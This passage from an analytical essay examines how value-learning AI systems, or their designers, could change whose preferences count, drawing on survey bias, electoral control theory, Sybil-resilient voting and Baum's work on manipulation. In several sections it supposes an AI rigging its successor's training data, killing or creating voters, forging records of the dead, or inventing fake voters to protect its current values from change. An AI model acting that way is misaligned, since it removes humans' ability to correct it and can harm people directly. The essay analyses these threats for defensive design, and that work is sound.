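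$$m_{t+1}=(1-a)h+a\,m_t,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m_{t+1}-h=a\,(m_t-h)$$

With $a=20\%$, an error of 30 points shrinks to 6 after one round and 1.2 after two. With $a=80\%$, the error is still about 19 points after two rounds. The real answers gradually correct the model, as long as people keep supplying them.

Chat models usually give the answer they rate best instead of reproducing how people disagree. Suppose 45% of people prefer blunt criticism, and a model again writes 20% of the responses but always gives whichever answer it predicts most people prefer. Measured support for bluntness will be $0.8\times45\%+20\%=56\%$ if the model predicts that most people prefer bluntness, and 36% if it predicts that most prefer gentleness. The next model will learn whichever majority the survey shows, so either prediction confirms itself, and more survey rounds won't settle which is right. At this level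 of contamination, the present model's prediction survives whenever true support for bluntness is between 37.5% and 62.5%.

When survey workers use a model to answer questions and those answers help train its successor, the learning process is riggable, because the model's behaviour affects what the successor learns. This can happen without anyone intending it. The workers may only want to finish quickly, and the model may have no information that its answers will be used for training. An audit of respondents' demographics would not detect the problem, because each account belongs to a real person whose age and region are correctly recorded.

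### Random sampling, weighting and identity checks

One way to reduce bias in a sample is to invite people at random from a list of the target population. The organiser, or an AI working for the organiser, then can't choose who is invited, whereas an algorithm that picks the most informative annotators does choose who takes part. But the people who reply are not a random sample of those invited. The survey that found 55% support could have invited people at random and still been wrong because opponents were less likely to reply. Whoever draws up the list also decides who is in the target population. For example, a list of a company's account holders will not include people who have left.

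Weighting corrects for some of the difference between the people invited to a survey and those who respond. Pew Research Center, which runs a standing panel of Americans, first weights each member by how likely they were to be recruited. It then adjusts the weights to correct for people who refused to join or dropped out, so that the weighted panel matches known facts about the population.

Weighting corrects only for the characteristics that the organiser adjusts for. Suppose half the population is young and half is old, and 70% of the young and 30% of the old support some rule, so true support is 50%. If 1.25% of the young and 0.75% of the old respond, whatever their opinion, the raw result will be 55%. Giving the two age groups equal weight brings it back to 50%. But if both age groups are evenly split and supporters respond more often in each, at 1.1% against 0.9%, the result is 55% both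 before and after weighting. Interest in AI could easily produce this second pattern, and censuses don't measure it, so the organiser has no census figures to weight by. The organiser also has some influence over the result through its choice of weights, since it could try several sets and publish the one it liked best.

An organiser cannot fully avoid the problem by asking a few people what the public thinks, because their estimates partly repeat their own opinions and would change if different people were asked. Agis Lerner and colleagues asked their 1,000 annotators for both their own view of fair moderation and the average American's. The two answers matched most of the time in every demographic group, from 73% for LGBTQ+ people to 90% for people over 67. Annotators whose education had ended with high school were more likely than graduates to want two similar comments treated alike, and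 also more likely to think the average American wanted this.

Identity checks, such as requiring an official document or a verified bank account, make it much harder for one person to submit fifty responses under invented names. Some voting rules also limit what someone can gain by inventing participants, usually by making the result less sensitive to real ones. But identity checks can't prove that an account's owner wrote the answers. They also exclude people who have no documents and deter those who don't want an AI company to know what they think. If those people tend to hold different views, the real responses become less representative. Interviews in person or by telephone avoid some of these problems but cost much more per answer.

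### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen partly by lottery, who meet to study a question before they vote on it. Organisers usually write to thousands of randomly chosen households and ask for volunteers. They then use a second lottery to select a group that matches the population on characteristics such as age, region and education. For Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, organisers wrote to 30,000 households. Fewer than 2,000 people volunteered, and the organisers chose 110 of them by lottery.

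Meeting in person makes it very difficult to introduce fake participants, and members have time to understand an unfamiliar subject. In the pilot for the 2023 consultation, Huang and colleagues tried to teach people about AI, but the data problems persisted, so they screened out those who had no familiarity with it. They recommend more education and more time for deliberation if others repeat the process in communities with little experience of generative AI.

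Volunteers still differ from people who ignore the letter. The second lottery can make the assembly match the census, but it can't correct for volunteers' interest in the subject unless the organisers ask about it beforehand, as some climate assemblies have done. An assembly of 110 is also too small to measure opinion precisely. Even if its members were chosen at random from an evenly divided population, its vote would typically be about five points off. Its result is better treated as evidence of what people conclude after studying a question.

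That conclusion depends on what the members study. Somebody chooses the speakers, writes the briefing papers, leads the discussions and decides which options go to a vote. An AI that did this work could influence the result without choosing any of the members. It would have several weekends to do so, whereas a few follow-up questions were enough to lead some of Claude's users from productivity to family life.

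An organiser can limit its own influence by publishing the invitation list, the questions, and how it will weight and combine the answers before it sees any responses, and by having an outside body run the process. If the organiser is an AI company, it also has to say in advance what it will do with the result. Otherwise it can adopt the recommendations it likes and call the others impractical. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts.

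## Adding and removing voters in elections

An election's organiser may control the electoral roll, much as a survey's organiser decides whom to invite, and could then add or remove people whose votes are easy to predict. Voting theorists call this electoral control. In *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1987) imagine an organiser who knows how everyone will vote and wants to make a losing candidate win. The organiser can register people from a fixed list, strike voters off the roll, or divide the electorate into committees. The voters are honest and never change their minds. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2010), in *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections*, credit this work, which appeared in 1992, with opening the field.

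Bartholdi and colleagues wanted to find out whether controlling an election could be difficult even for an organiser who knew every voter's preferences. They didn't think real organisers know this much. A value learner that can predict each person's ratings would come closer to having this knowledge than most election officials do.

### Reversing a vote of 52 to 48

Under plurality voting, the candidate with the most first-choice votes wins. Under Condorcet voting, a candidate wins if they would beat each of the others in a two-way contest. Such a candidate may not exist, since one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. With only two candidates, both methods amount to majority vote.

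Suppose 52 of 100 voters prefer A and 48 prefer B. An organiser who wants B to win can remove five of A's supporters, which leaves B ahead 48 to 47. Removing four would produce a tie. Registering five new supporters of B would let B win 53 to 52, and replacing three of A's supporters with three of B's would let B win 51 to 49.

Removing voters takes more work when there are more candidates. If rival $i$ is $n_i$ votes ahead of the organiser's favourite, the organiser has to remove $n_i+1$ of that rival's supporters. The total is $\sum_i(n_i+1)$ over every rival who is level or ahead. For example, if A has 40 votes, B has 35 and C has 25, the organiser has to remove 16 of A's supporters and 11 of B's, or 27 voters in all, to make C win. Adding voters takes only 16 new supporters of C, because each new vote for C counts against both rivals.

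The organiser can also change the result without adding or removing anyone, by splitting the voters into two committees. Each committee nominates a candidate by plurality, and then everybody votes on the two nominees. In the same election, suppose A's supporters prefer B to C, and everyone else's second choice is A. A would beat B by 65 to 35 and C by 75 to 25 in head-to-head votes. But if the organiser puts B's 35 supporters in one committee and C's 25 in the other, with 20 of A's supporters in each, the committees nominate B and C, and B wins the final by 75 to 25. *Complexity of Control by Partitioning Veto and Maximin Elections* (2016) describes this as remotely related to gerrymandering, the drawing of election districts to favour one side.

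Majority vote is open to all this even though it meets two standard conditions of fairness. It treats voters alike, because the result depends only on how many people cast each kind of ballot. It also has neutrality between options. If $P_A(x,y)$ is the probability that A wins with $x$ votes for A and $y$ for B, this condition requires

$$P_A(x,y)=P_B(y,x)$$

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, majority vote is the only rule that treats all voters equally, treats both options equally, and always makes an option that is tied or ahead win if someone switches to it. But none of these conditions limits who gets to vote.

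### Why computational difficulty is weak protection

Bartholdi and colleagues asked how hard it is for an organiser to work out whether control is possible in a given election:

| What the organiser does | Plurality voting | Condorcet voting |
|---|---|---|
| Adds voters | Easy | Hard |
| Removes voters | Easy | Hard |
| Splits voters into committees | Easy | Hard |
| Adds candidates | Hard | Control is impossible |
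| Removes candidates | Hard | Easy |
| Splits candidates between rounds | Hard | Easy |

"Hard" here means NP-complete. No known method solves every case of such a problem quickly, and running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

Under plurality voting, each voter counts for one candidate, so the organiser only has to count supporters. Under Condorcet voting, each voter affects every two-way contest, and someone who helps in one may do harm in another. The proof for adding voters uses this conflict. Suppose seven registered voters all rank C below 30 rivals, and each unregistered person ranks three of those rivals above C. An organiser who may register up to ten people can make C win only by finding ten people, no two of whom rank the same rival above C. Each rival then beats C on eight ballots and loses on nine. If two of the ten rank the same rival above C, that rival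 beats C by nine to eight. With 100 unregistered people, there are about 17 trillion possible groups of ten.

Bartholdi and colleagues suggested that such rules might resist even an organiser with a large computer and perfect information. They also acknowledged the argument's main weakness, which is that NP-completeness shows that some large elections are hard to control but doesn't show how often hard cases occur.

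Choosing which voters to remove may not be hard when an election has few candidates. Three candidates can be ranked in only six ways, so the organiser just has to decide how many voters with each ranking to remove. There are 252 ways to divide five removals among six rankings, and a computer could try them all almost instantly. If people are choosing between two chatbot responses, the organiser only has to count how many prefer each one.

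A capable organiser also doesn't need a perfect solution. The puzzle above is hard because the organiser can register only ten people. Someone who can remove 20 voters when 12 would be enough may succeed with a rough method, such as repeatedly removing whichever voter most hinders their goal. The difficulty of planning such changes also doesn't prevent unplanned ones, such as dissatisfied users leaving.

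### Invented voters

The organiser in these models can register only people who exist, but online, one person can often open several accounts and vote with all of them. A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by doing this. Majority vote isn't, because someone on the losing side of a 52–48 vote could reverse it with five extra accounts.

*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2008) identifies every false-name-proof rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never gives anyone a reason to abstain. With some fixed probability, such a rule ignores the votes and picks an option at random. The rest of the time, it draws two options at random. If all the voters prefer the same one, that option wins. Otherwise, a coin toss decides between the two.

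These rules hardly respond to votes. If 999,999 people prefer A and one prefers B, each option has a 50% chance of winning. Even unanimous support has little effect when there are many options. If everyone ranks the same option first among ten, it can win only if it is one of the two drawn, so its chance of winning is at most 20%, compared with 10% if nobody had voted.

The two-option case shows why. If A and B have one vote each, A must have a 50% chance of winning, because the rule treats the options alike. If a second vote for A raised that chance, A's first supporter could gain by casting it under a false name. If it lowered the chance, a genuine second supporter would do better not to vote. So $P_A(2,1)=P_A(1,1)=\tfrac12$, and the same argument applies to each further vote.

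The definition of false-name-proofness assumes that whoever opens the extra accounts already has a genuine vote, so even a false-name-proof rule doesn't protect against a value learner that invents people. If all the real voters prefer A, an AI with no vote of its own could invent a single supporter of B and give B a 50% chance of winning.

### Making extra votes expensive

Conitzer's result assumes that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, suppose instead that each one costs $c$, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. The most responsive false-name-proof rule for two options then gives the leader, A, the probability

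$$P_A(x_A,x_B)=\min\left\{1,\ \tfrac12+c\,(x_A-x_B)\right\}$$

as long as both options have some votes. A unanimous choice always wins. With $c=0.15$, a lead of one vote gives A a 65% chance, and a lead of four makes victory certain. An extra vote raises the chance of winning by at most 0.15 and costs 0.15, so nobody gains by casting it. In a large electorate the lead is usually big enough to settle the matter, and the probability that the majority's choice wins approaches 1.

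This works only if fake votes are expensive compared with the value of the result. The fake survey responses in Westwood's study cost about five cents each. If the result is worth $1,000 to someone, $c$ is 0.00005. A lead of 52 to 48 then gives A a 50.02% chance of winning, and A needs a lead of 10,000 votes to be certain of winning. Wagman and Conitzer's example of a cost was the effort of solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots, to open a new e-mail account. That may not be much of an obstacle for an AI agent that passes nearly every attention check in a survey.

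Groups can also share the cost of extra votes. If the vote is tied at two each and $c=0.15$, A's two supporters can agree to cast one extra vote apiece. This raises A's chance from 50% to 80%, so each of them gains 0.30 for a cost of 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that resists such agreements, but it responds much less to genuine votes. Under this rule, a 52–48 lead gives A about a 51% chance when $c=0.15$. When $c=0.1$ and the electorate is very large, a two-to-one majority wins only about 57% of the time.

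An organiser can instead check identities, but this has the same drawbacks as in surveys. It would also not stop copies of a digital mind from voting if each copy counted as a person.

### Favouring the status quo

Another solution, proposed in *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017), is to include the status quo as an option in every vote and treat it differently from the others. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, use this idea to limit the power of Sybils, which are fake or duplicate identities. They want a voting rule that has both safety, meaning that Sybils can't change the status quo against the will of the genuine majority, and liveness, meaning that genuine voters can still change it despite the Sybils.

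If a fraction $\sigma$ of the votes are fake, Shahaf and colleagues require a proposal to win more than $\tfrac12+\tfrac{\sigma}{2}$ of all votes. In the worst case every fake supports the proposal, so its share with exactly half of the genuine voters is

$$\sigma+\frac{1-\sigma}{2}=\frac12+\frac{\sigma}{2}$$

If ten of 100 votes are fake, a proposal needs 56 votes to pass, which guarantees that at least 46 of the 90 genuine voters support it. If all the fake votes go against the proposal, it needs support from 56 of the 90 genuine voters, or about 62%. Once a third of the votes are fake, a proposal they all oppose fails even if every genuine voter supports it. A proposal that won by 52 to 48 would fail if the organiser believed that four or more votes were fake.

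The organiser therefore needs a good estimate of $\sigma$. Shahaf and colleagues suggest inspecting a random sample of voters, perhaps by looking at their Facebook profiles, and adding a margin of safety. This was more reliable before AI could write convincing profiles. Suppose 20 of 100 votes are fake but the organiser estimates ten. The threshold is still 56 votes, so the fakes can change the status quo with the support of only 36 of the 80 genuine voters.

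Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, add people who don't vote. If $\mu$ is the share of the whole population made up of genuine voters who stay away, a rule can guarantee both safety and liveness only if

$$3\sigma+2\mu<1$$

The method adds imaginary votes for the status quo. Suppose a population of 100 contains 10 fake voters, 30 genuine voters who stay away and 60 genuine voters who take part. The fakes and the participating genuine voters cast 70 votes, and the method adds 40 imaginary ones, so a proposal needs 56 of the 70 to win a majority of all 110. Even if all ten fakes voted for the proposal and everyone who stayed away opposed it, at least 46 of the 90 genuine voters would support it.

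If half the genuine voters are absent, no rule can guarantee both properties, even if there are no fake voters, because the absent half might all disagree with those who voted. Real participation can be far lower. Meir and colleagues cite a 2006 budget vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part. But if those who vote are a random sample of the genuine population, both properties are possible as long as fewer than a third of the votes cast are fake.

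The same calculation can protect against removing voters if the organiser counts the removed people as absent. If an AI has deleted every record of them, $\mu$ will appear smaller than it is, and the threshold will be too low.

These rules also help anyone who prefers the status quo, which for a value learner might be its current values. A system could protect these values by creating some obviously fake voters, which would raise the organiser's estimate of $\sigma$ and make change harder to approve. If the estimate reached one third, the genuine voters might be unable to change the system's values even if they all agreed.

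### Tactical voting

In tactical voting, the same people vote, but some of them misreport what they want. Baum points out that this is what voting theorists usually mean by "manipulation". Suppose A has 45 votes, B has 40 and C has 15, and C's supporters prefer B to A. If they pretend that B is their first choice, B wins 55 to 45.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a theorem in the 1970s about voting rules that don't use chance, let voters rank three or more options in any order, and allow every option to win. Under any such rule, either one person dictates the result or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. The theorem doesn't cover majority vote between two options, where nobody gains by voting for the option they like less. But changing who votes is still an easy way to control the result, as the 52–48 example shows.

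*Manipulation of Schemes That Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) extended the analysis to rules that use chance. It showed that honesty is always a voter's best policy only if the rule is a random mixture of simpler rules, each of which either depends on one person or considers just two options. One such rule draws a single ballot at random and elects its first choice. Although nobody gains by lying under this rule, anyone can still gain by adding ballots, but the gain grows gradually. In the 52–48 vote, removing five of A's supporters would raise B's chance from 48% to 50.5%, while under majority vote it would turn B's certain defeat into certain victory.

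### Who the voters are in research on AI preference data

Researchers now apply voting theory to the ratings that train chatbots, but they often take the respondents as given. A June 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues defines a target population of annotators and treats each rater as a random draw from it. The survey lists the step from sampled annotators to a wider population of users among the things a reward model has to get right, but its formal analysis of how to combine the ratings starts with the population already defined.

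They pay closer attention to changes in the set of responses. Their survey shows that Bradley–Terry training can be sensitive to near-duplicates, because in ideal conditions it ranks responses as the Borda count does. Suppose 52 raters prefer response X to response Y and 48 prefer Y to X. If we then add Y′, a slightly worse paraphrase of Y, the 52 rank the responses X, Y, Y′, and the 48 rank them Y, Y′, X. With two points for each first place and one for each second, X gets 104 points and Y gets 148, so Y wins. Removing five of X's supporters from the original comparison would also have made Y win, but here the raters and their opinions haven't changed. In electoral control, this is called adding candidates. A chatbot that writes the responses people compare is therefore supplying the candidates in its own election, though it may not intend to influence the result.

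In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) treat the choice of respondents as an open question. They start from everyone an AI system will affect, including small children and animals, who may need others to represent them. Developers could then select a representative sample, as organisers do for citizens' assemblies, let people elect representatives, or let each person delegate their say to someone else, who could delegate it again. Conitzer and colleagues note that researchers have mostly recruited raters through services such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, and argue that the choice of raters deserves more thought. They discuss how designers should choose respondents, but not whether the AI could change who is available to be chosen.

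Delegation might also help with low turnout. Meir and colleagues found that adding votes for the status quo works well even with few active voters, if those voters are a random sample of the genuine population and everyone else delegates to the active voter whose views are closest to their own. This result would be less reassuring if an AI decided whose views were closest.

Baum's 2024 paper goes further and treats changes to the respondents as a form of attack. He criticises earlier work on AI and social choice for taking society's values as fixed, apart from the designers' decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation. The manipulations he lists include giving standing only to allies, asking loaded questions and gerrymandering. Baum argues that designers need a separate ethical standard to tell acceptable from unacceptable influence. They can't get it by asking the population, because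 the answer would depend on who had already been added or removed.

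## Changing who exists by killing opponents or creating supporters

Killing a voter changes the count in the same way as striking them off the electoral roll, but it can't be reversed, whereas a voter who is struck off can complain and have a court restore their name. Baum's 2024 paper opens with a case in which someone who wants an AI to follow a particular ethical view kills everyone who holds a different one. If the AI's designers told it to follow the combined values of everyone currently alive, it will correctly find that all of society agrees with the killer.

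Baum calls this kind of work red teaming, looking for ways to abuse a system so that its designers can prepare for them. He defines manipulation as any action that changes society's combined values to suit the person acting. This definition covers teaching ethics and, as he points out, writing his own paper, whereas philosophers often reserve the word for deception and pressure.

### Changing the rules or changing the people

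Baum sorts manipulations by which decision they affect and by whether they change the system's design or what happens when people use it:

| | Changing the design | Changing what happens in use |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Give standing only to allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | None |

The last cell is empty because he treats any change to how a system combines values as a design change, even if a hacker makes it after launch.

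Designers can make a biased design look principled. They could give everyone an equal say or give more say to people who feel strongly. They could measure people's values as they are now or as they would be after long reflection. Baum considers all these options ethically defensible, so designers who can predict the results could pick the options that produce the result they want, then cite the principles behind them. With three defensible options for each of the three decisions, they would have 27 designs to choose from.

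Manipulation in use does not change the rules. Baum's examples include the violence that kept Black Americans from voting, lies about the date of an election, and employers who refuse to give people time off to vote. The victims in these examples still have standing, meaning that their views are supposed to count, but a person who is killed loses standing if only living people have it.

Killings can affect which values an AI learns even if the killers had no interest in AI. Baum points out that Indigenous peoples were once the only inhabitants of the Americas and are now a small minority there, partly because of genocide. He says they tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations than other populations do. An AI that learns only from living people therefore gives those values less weight than it would if the genocide had not happened. He argues that designing a system without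 allowing for this means accepting that "might makes right".

### A world of two countries

Baum also imagines a world with two countries. One invests in AI research and the other in weapons. The first builds an advanced AI and, perhaps influenced by research on value alignment, designs it to follow the values of all current humans. The second country then kills everyone in the first, so the AI now follows the second country's values.

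If everyone has equal influence, a country with 10% of the world's people could raise its share of influence to 100% by killing everyone else, while a country with 90% has much less to gain. Baum expects the general prohibition on murder to discourage such killing, and thinks states would rarely consider it worthwhile unless the AI were extremely powerful. He also worries that an attacker could miscalculate. For example, governments had considered nuclear war for decades before anyone discovered nuclear winter, which would threaten the attacker too.

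The example leaves out how the AI would respond. An AI already acting for the people of the first country would presumably try to protect them, because they want to stay alive. The attackers would have to strike before it could, unless the designers had built an AI that is indifferent to changes in its values, like Armstrong's indifferent agent.

### When the AI changes the population

The manipulators Baum discusses are mostly people and governments, but an AI could also change the population whose values it learns. It would have a motive to do so if it gained more from some answers than from others, and if its rule for whose values to learn counted whoever existed after it had had a chance to act.

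Suppose 60 people prefer X and 40 prefer Y, and at the end of the year the AI will adopt whichever one most living people prefer. It can score 10 points by Y's standard but only 1 by X's. If 21 of X's supporters die, Y wins by 40 to 39 and the AI scores nine more points. The deaths wouldn't help it if it had to count the preferences of everyone who was alive before its launch.

The AI would judge the killings by the values it ended up with. If Y's supporters also abhor murder, those values would weigh heavily against killing 21 people. A shared belief that murder is wrong therefore gives some protection, as long as the AI learns that belief too. People have no comparable shared objection to creating 21 new supporters of Y, which would change the result just as well.

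Training can also reward an AI for deaths it didn't plan. Suppose a hospital trains its AI to raise patients' average satisfaction at the end of treatment. Seven patients would rate their care 8 out of 10, and three who are in constant pain would rate it 2, for an average of 6.2. If those three die before the survey, the average rises to 8. Deaths can shift the learned values even if training doesn't reward the deaths. An AI that schedules ambulances might neglect remote villages because of a mapping error, so more villagers die, and villagers may have different values from people in cities.

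### Creating supporters

In the vote between X and Y, creating 21 people and killing 21 people are equally effective. If the manipulator needs a larger majority, killing is more effective per person. A group with 10 members in a population of 100 could reach a share of about 90% by killing 89 opponents, but would have to create 800 supporters to do the same. However, the manipulator can only kill as many opponents as there are, while it can keep creating supporters for as long as it has the resources.

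Governments already try to influence who is born. Baum cites Israel's fertility policy, which aims partly to maintain a Jewish majority, and forced sterilisation in many countries to limit the size of certain groups. Birth policy usually works slowly. If one group has 52% of the population and another has 48%, and the smaller one grows one percentage point a year faster, it will take about eight years to catch up. The smaller group's children may also disagree with their parents. If a quarter of them side with the other group, each birth narrows the gap by only half a vote on average (0.75 − 0.25).

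Digital minds could remove both obstacles. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider software that has conscious experiences and desires, makes its own decisions, and might deserve moral consideration in its own right. Anyone with enough hardware could copy such a mind quickly, and each copy would start out mature, with the original's opinions. After 33 doublings, one mind would become about 8.6 billion, more than the number of living humans. Shulman and Bostrom point out that democratic principles would then entitle the digital minds to political control, including control over property rights.

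*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* also describes individual minds that get far more well-being from the same resources than any human could. A commentary, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper seems to confuse this with outweighing humans by number. The difference matters when designing a voting rule. If each mind has one vote, an extraordinarily happy mind has no more power than a miserable one, so a manipulator needs many supporters. If votes count in proportion to the strength of preferences, a few minds with very intense preferences might be enough.

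Software updates could combine killing and creation. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to favour deleting obsolete minds and replacing them with newer editions. If 100 million digital minds had votes and their owner replaced them with a version with slightly different opinions, the electorate could change overnight, even if the owner only wanted to save electricity. Baum adds that one successful cyberattack could change the values of a whole line of mass-produced minds, and he thinks this might be a reason to deny them standing.

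Shulman and Bostrom approach the problem by asking what humans would do if they could duplicate themselves. Societies would probably change their constitutions so that nobody could win an election by paying for the most "voting-clones". For example, a person and their copies might have to share one vote. Each of the $n$ minds in the group would then have $1/n$ of a vote, so making more copies would not increase the group's voting power.

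Vote-sharing treats each copy as a fraction of a citizen, even if the copy has as full a life as the original and has come to disagree with it. It also requires a rule for deciding what counts as a copy. An AI could give each new mind a different name, personality and set of memories but make them all prefer Y. If these minds counted as new individuals, each would have a full vote, but if they had to share their creator's vote, and the AI that made them had none, they would have no say.

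### Counting everyone alive on a set date

The simplest way to stop deaths and births from changing the result is to fix the list of people whose values count. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a superintelligent AI that would start from the billions of humans "as they exist today" and predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI would then act where those wishes agreed. A strong, settled wish held by 10% of people might block a weak, confused wish held by 60%, so this isn't a simple majority vote.

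Including everyone is partly an attempt at fairness. Yudkowsky thinks an AI's programmers deserve no more votes than anyone else. He asks what advice he would give al-Qaeda if it were building such an AI. He couldn't persuade its programmers to include only people like him, and they couldn't persuade him to include only Muslims, but each could advise the other to include everyone. He also hopes including everyone would leave people with no reason to fight over the AI.

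Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* includes young children and tribes who have never heard of AI in this roster, because they will live in the future that the AI shapes and it would be unkind to ignore them. It leaves out the dead and nonhuman animals, partly because they can't support the project or get angry at being left out, and partly because living humans can add them later if that turns out to be right. If the designers included all mammals at the start and this was a mistake, the animals' votes might prevent anyone from correcting it.

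A commenter on Arbital doubts that equal votes for living humans would keep the peace. Equal votes would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, whose cooperation the project might need. Weighting votes by present influence would meet this objection, but it would reward anyone who gained influence by force. Shulman and Bostrom raise a similar worry about weights that depend on bargaining power.

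Yudkowsky expects inclusion to prevent fighting, but in Baum's example it gives the second country a reason to attack. Both can be right, depending on the cutoff date for who counts. If the AI counts everyone who was alive before the attack, the victims still count and the attackers gain no influence over its values. If the cutoff is still in the future, people have a reason to kill opponents or have more children before then.

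The designers could also choose a date that suited them. Yudkowsky calls it "gerrymandering" to search through acceptable designs for one you particularly like. If the first design fails, he would allow about three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future ($\log_2 3\approx1.6$). He would be extremely reluctant to allow sixteen (4 bits).

The AI would need a record of what everyone on the list valued on the date the list was fixed. If it had only their names and learned their values later, it could kill someone before they answered, and that person's values would go unmeasured even though they still counted. Yudkowsky imagines using a detailed model of each person's mind, which nobody knows how to make.

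The main injustice is to people born later, who would have no vote. After a century, almost all the votes would belong to people who had died. Yudkowsky answers that the roster is only a starting point. Its members' idealised wishes could lead to replacing the whole procedure, or to extending citizenship to chimpanzees in the next round. But he admits that the roster could also shrink. If 80% of people turned out to be selfish at heart, they might exclude the other 20%.

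One defence of Yudkowsky's proposal is that killing people would be pointless if everyone's idealised wishes agreed, because the survivors would want what the victims had wanted. Yudkowsky does expect learning and reflection to remove many disagreements. But where idealised wishes still differ, as with his selfish majority, the outcome depends on whose wishes are counted.

The number of people a manipulator would have to add also depends on how the system handles disagreement. Arbital discusses a form of bargaining in which, if talks fail, a randomly chosen participant becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of participants want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. If talks fail, the other participants can expect

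$$0.99\times 1+0.01\times(-100)=-0.01$$

An empty future is worth 0, so they would do better to give the 1% all the resources in exchange for doing no harm. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with pointing this out. If new minds can still be added to the roster, someone could therefore take control by creating about 83 million spiteful digital minds, instead of the roughly eight billion that a majority vote would require.

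### Counting those who would have existed without the AI

Designers could instead tell the AI to count the people who would have existed if nobody had switched it on. This extends the counterfactual remedy to the whole population from the example of the child and its parents. The AI would still count anyone it kills but not anyone it creates. This method also resists Baum's two-country attack, because the second country attacked only to influence the AI and would otherwise have left its victims alive. Unlike counting only the people alive on a fixed date, it includes later generations.

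It wouldn't correct for violence that had nothing to do with AI. Correcting for that would require designers to imagine a different history, as Baum does when he considers how many Indigenous people there would be if the genocide had not happened. He thinks there would be many more but doesn't estimate how many, partly because imported diseases might have killed a great many people even if the European migrants had meant no harm.

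A small change in such an estimate can reverse the result. Suppose 5 of 100 people belong to a group that survived a genocide, and 80% of that group want the AI to give more weight to future generations, compared with 45% of everyone else. Overall support is about 47%. If designers estimate that the group would otherwise have had 15 members, and leave the other 95 people as they are, support rises to 49.8%. If they estimate 30 members, it rises to 53.4%. Designers who wanted a particular result could look for a historian's estimate that produces it.

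A counterfactual roster also leaves out real people. If the AI discovers a drug that saves a girl's life, she is not on the roster, because she would have died without the drug. Small changes in people's daily lives also affect when they conceive children and therefore which children they have. Shulman and Bostrom mention such "butterfly effects" when discussing duties to future people. Once an AI had been in wide use for a few generations, hardly anyone alive would be on the roster, and the AI would be working for people who had never existed and could not be consulted.

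It would have to estimate those people's values, and nobody could check its estimates. Any bias in its model of them would also bias the learned values. Designers might reduce this problem by keeping real people on the roster and weighting groups to match the estimated population, as pollsters do. But they would have to decide which groups mattered, and nobody could tell whether the girl saved by the drug held the same views as the people she represented.

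### Counting future and past people

Learning values from everyone who will ever live would stop designers from favouring the present by leaving out later generations. But an AI that can influence births also influences who those generations are. If it creates a future full of people who prefer X, most of the people it learns from will prefer X, and it can claim to have followed their wishes. It could justify a future full of people who prefer Y in the same way.

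Present people would also have little say. If a trillion people live after us, today's eight billion or so make up less than 1% of the voters. Giving each generation an equal share of the vote, whatever its size, would reduce the advantage of creating enormous numbers of people, but the AI could still influence who is in each generation.

In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius mentions that proxies could represent future generations. This would keep the AI from gaining votes by creating people, as long as it couldn't choose the proxies or the forecasts they relied on. But a proxy can only guess what people not yet born will want. If several candidates make different guesses, whoever appoints the proxy has some control over which guess the AI uses.

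Counting the preferences of the dead would remove one reason to kill people, because people who were killed would keep their votes. Nobody can add people to the past, but an AI could destroy or forge records of what the dead believed. The living would lose most of their influence, since the dead outnumber them by more than ten to one. New minds would still get votes, so the count would need a cutoff date to keep an AI from swaying the result by creating supporters.

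Counting the dead could also hold the living to outdated values. To warn programmers against writing in their own values, Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build an AI that pursues glorious deaths in battle. Those Greeks might have changed their minds if idealised, but their recorded values would stay the same. Arbital's own reason for leaving out the dead is that the living are a simple group to agree on and include everyone involved in politics today. It says the idealised wishes of dead humans would still probably be less alien than those of animals. If a large majority of the living, in their idealised form, thought it fair to include someone like the late physicist Leo Szilard, the AI could add him later.

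### Who decides who the people are

Democratic theorists call the problem of choosing an electorate the boundary problem. According to Arrhenius, they wrote very little about it until Robert Dahl and Frederick Whelan addressed it in the 1980s. Suppose 100 humans live alongside 150 digital minds, and someone proposes giving the digital minds the vote. If only humans decide, the proposal fails by 90 to 10. If everyone decides and all the digital minds support it, it passes by 160 to 90. In both cases, the electorate votes to keep itself as it is. They could hold an earlier vote on which electorate should decide, but that vote would need an electorate too, and so on without end.

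Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* describes three main solutions: giving a say to everyone a decision affects, to everyone subject to it, or to everyone who shares national, social or cultural ties. The first two have the most support. An AI might be able to influence who qualifies under any of them, for example by bringing more people under its authority or by forming close ties between digital minds and a human community. Shulman and Bostrom note that people may develop closer social ties to the AIs they work with than to strangers on the other side of the world.

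Other theorists choose an electorate by asking which one would best promote values such as equality, solidarity or peace. This avoids the endless series of votes, but only by relying on values that the electorate didn't choose. Designers of a value learner also have to rely on such values when they decide whose values the AI will learn. For neutrality, they have to choose a roster that the AI's actions can't change, but it doesn't need to be the uniquely correct one.

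### Three tests of a manipulation

Baum offers three tests for distinguishing good manipulations from bad ones:

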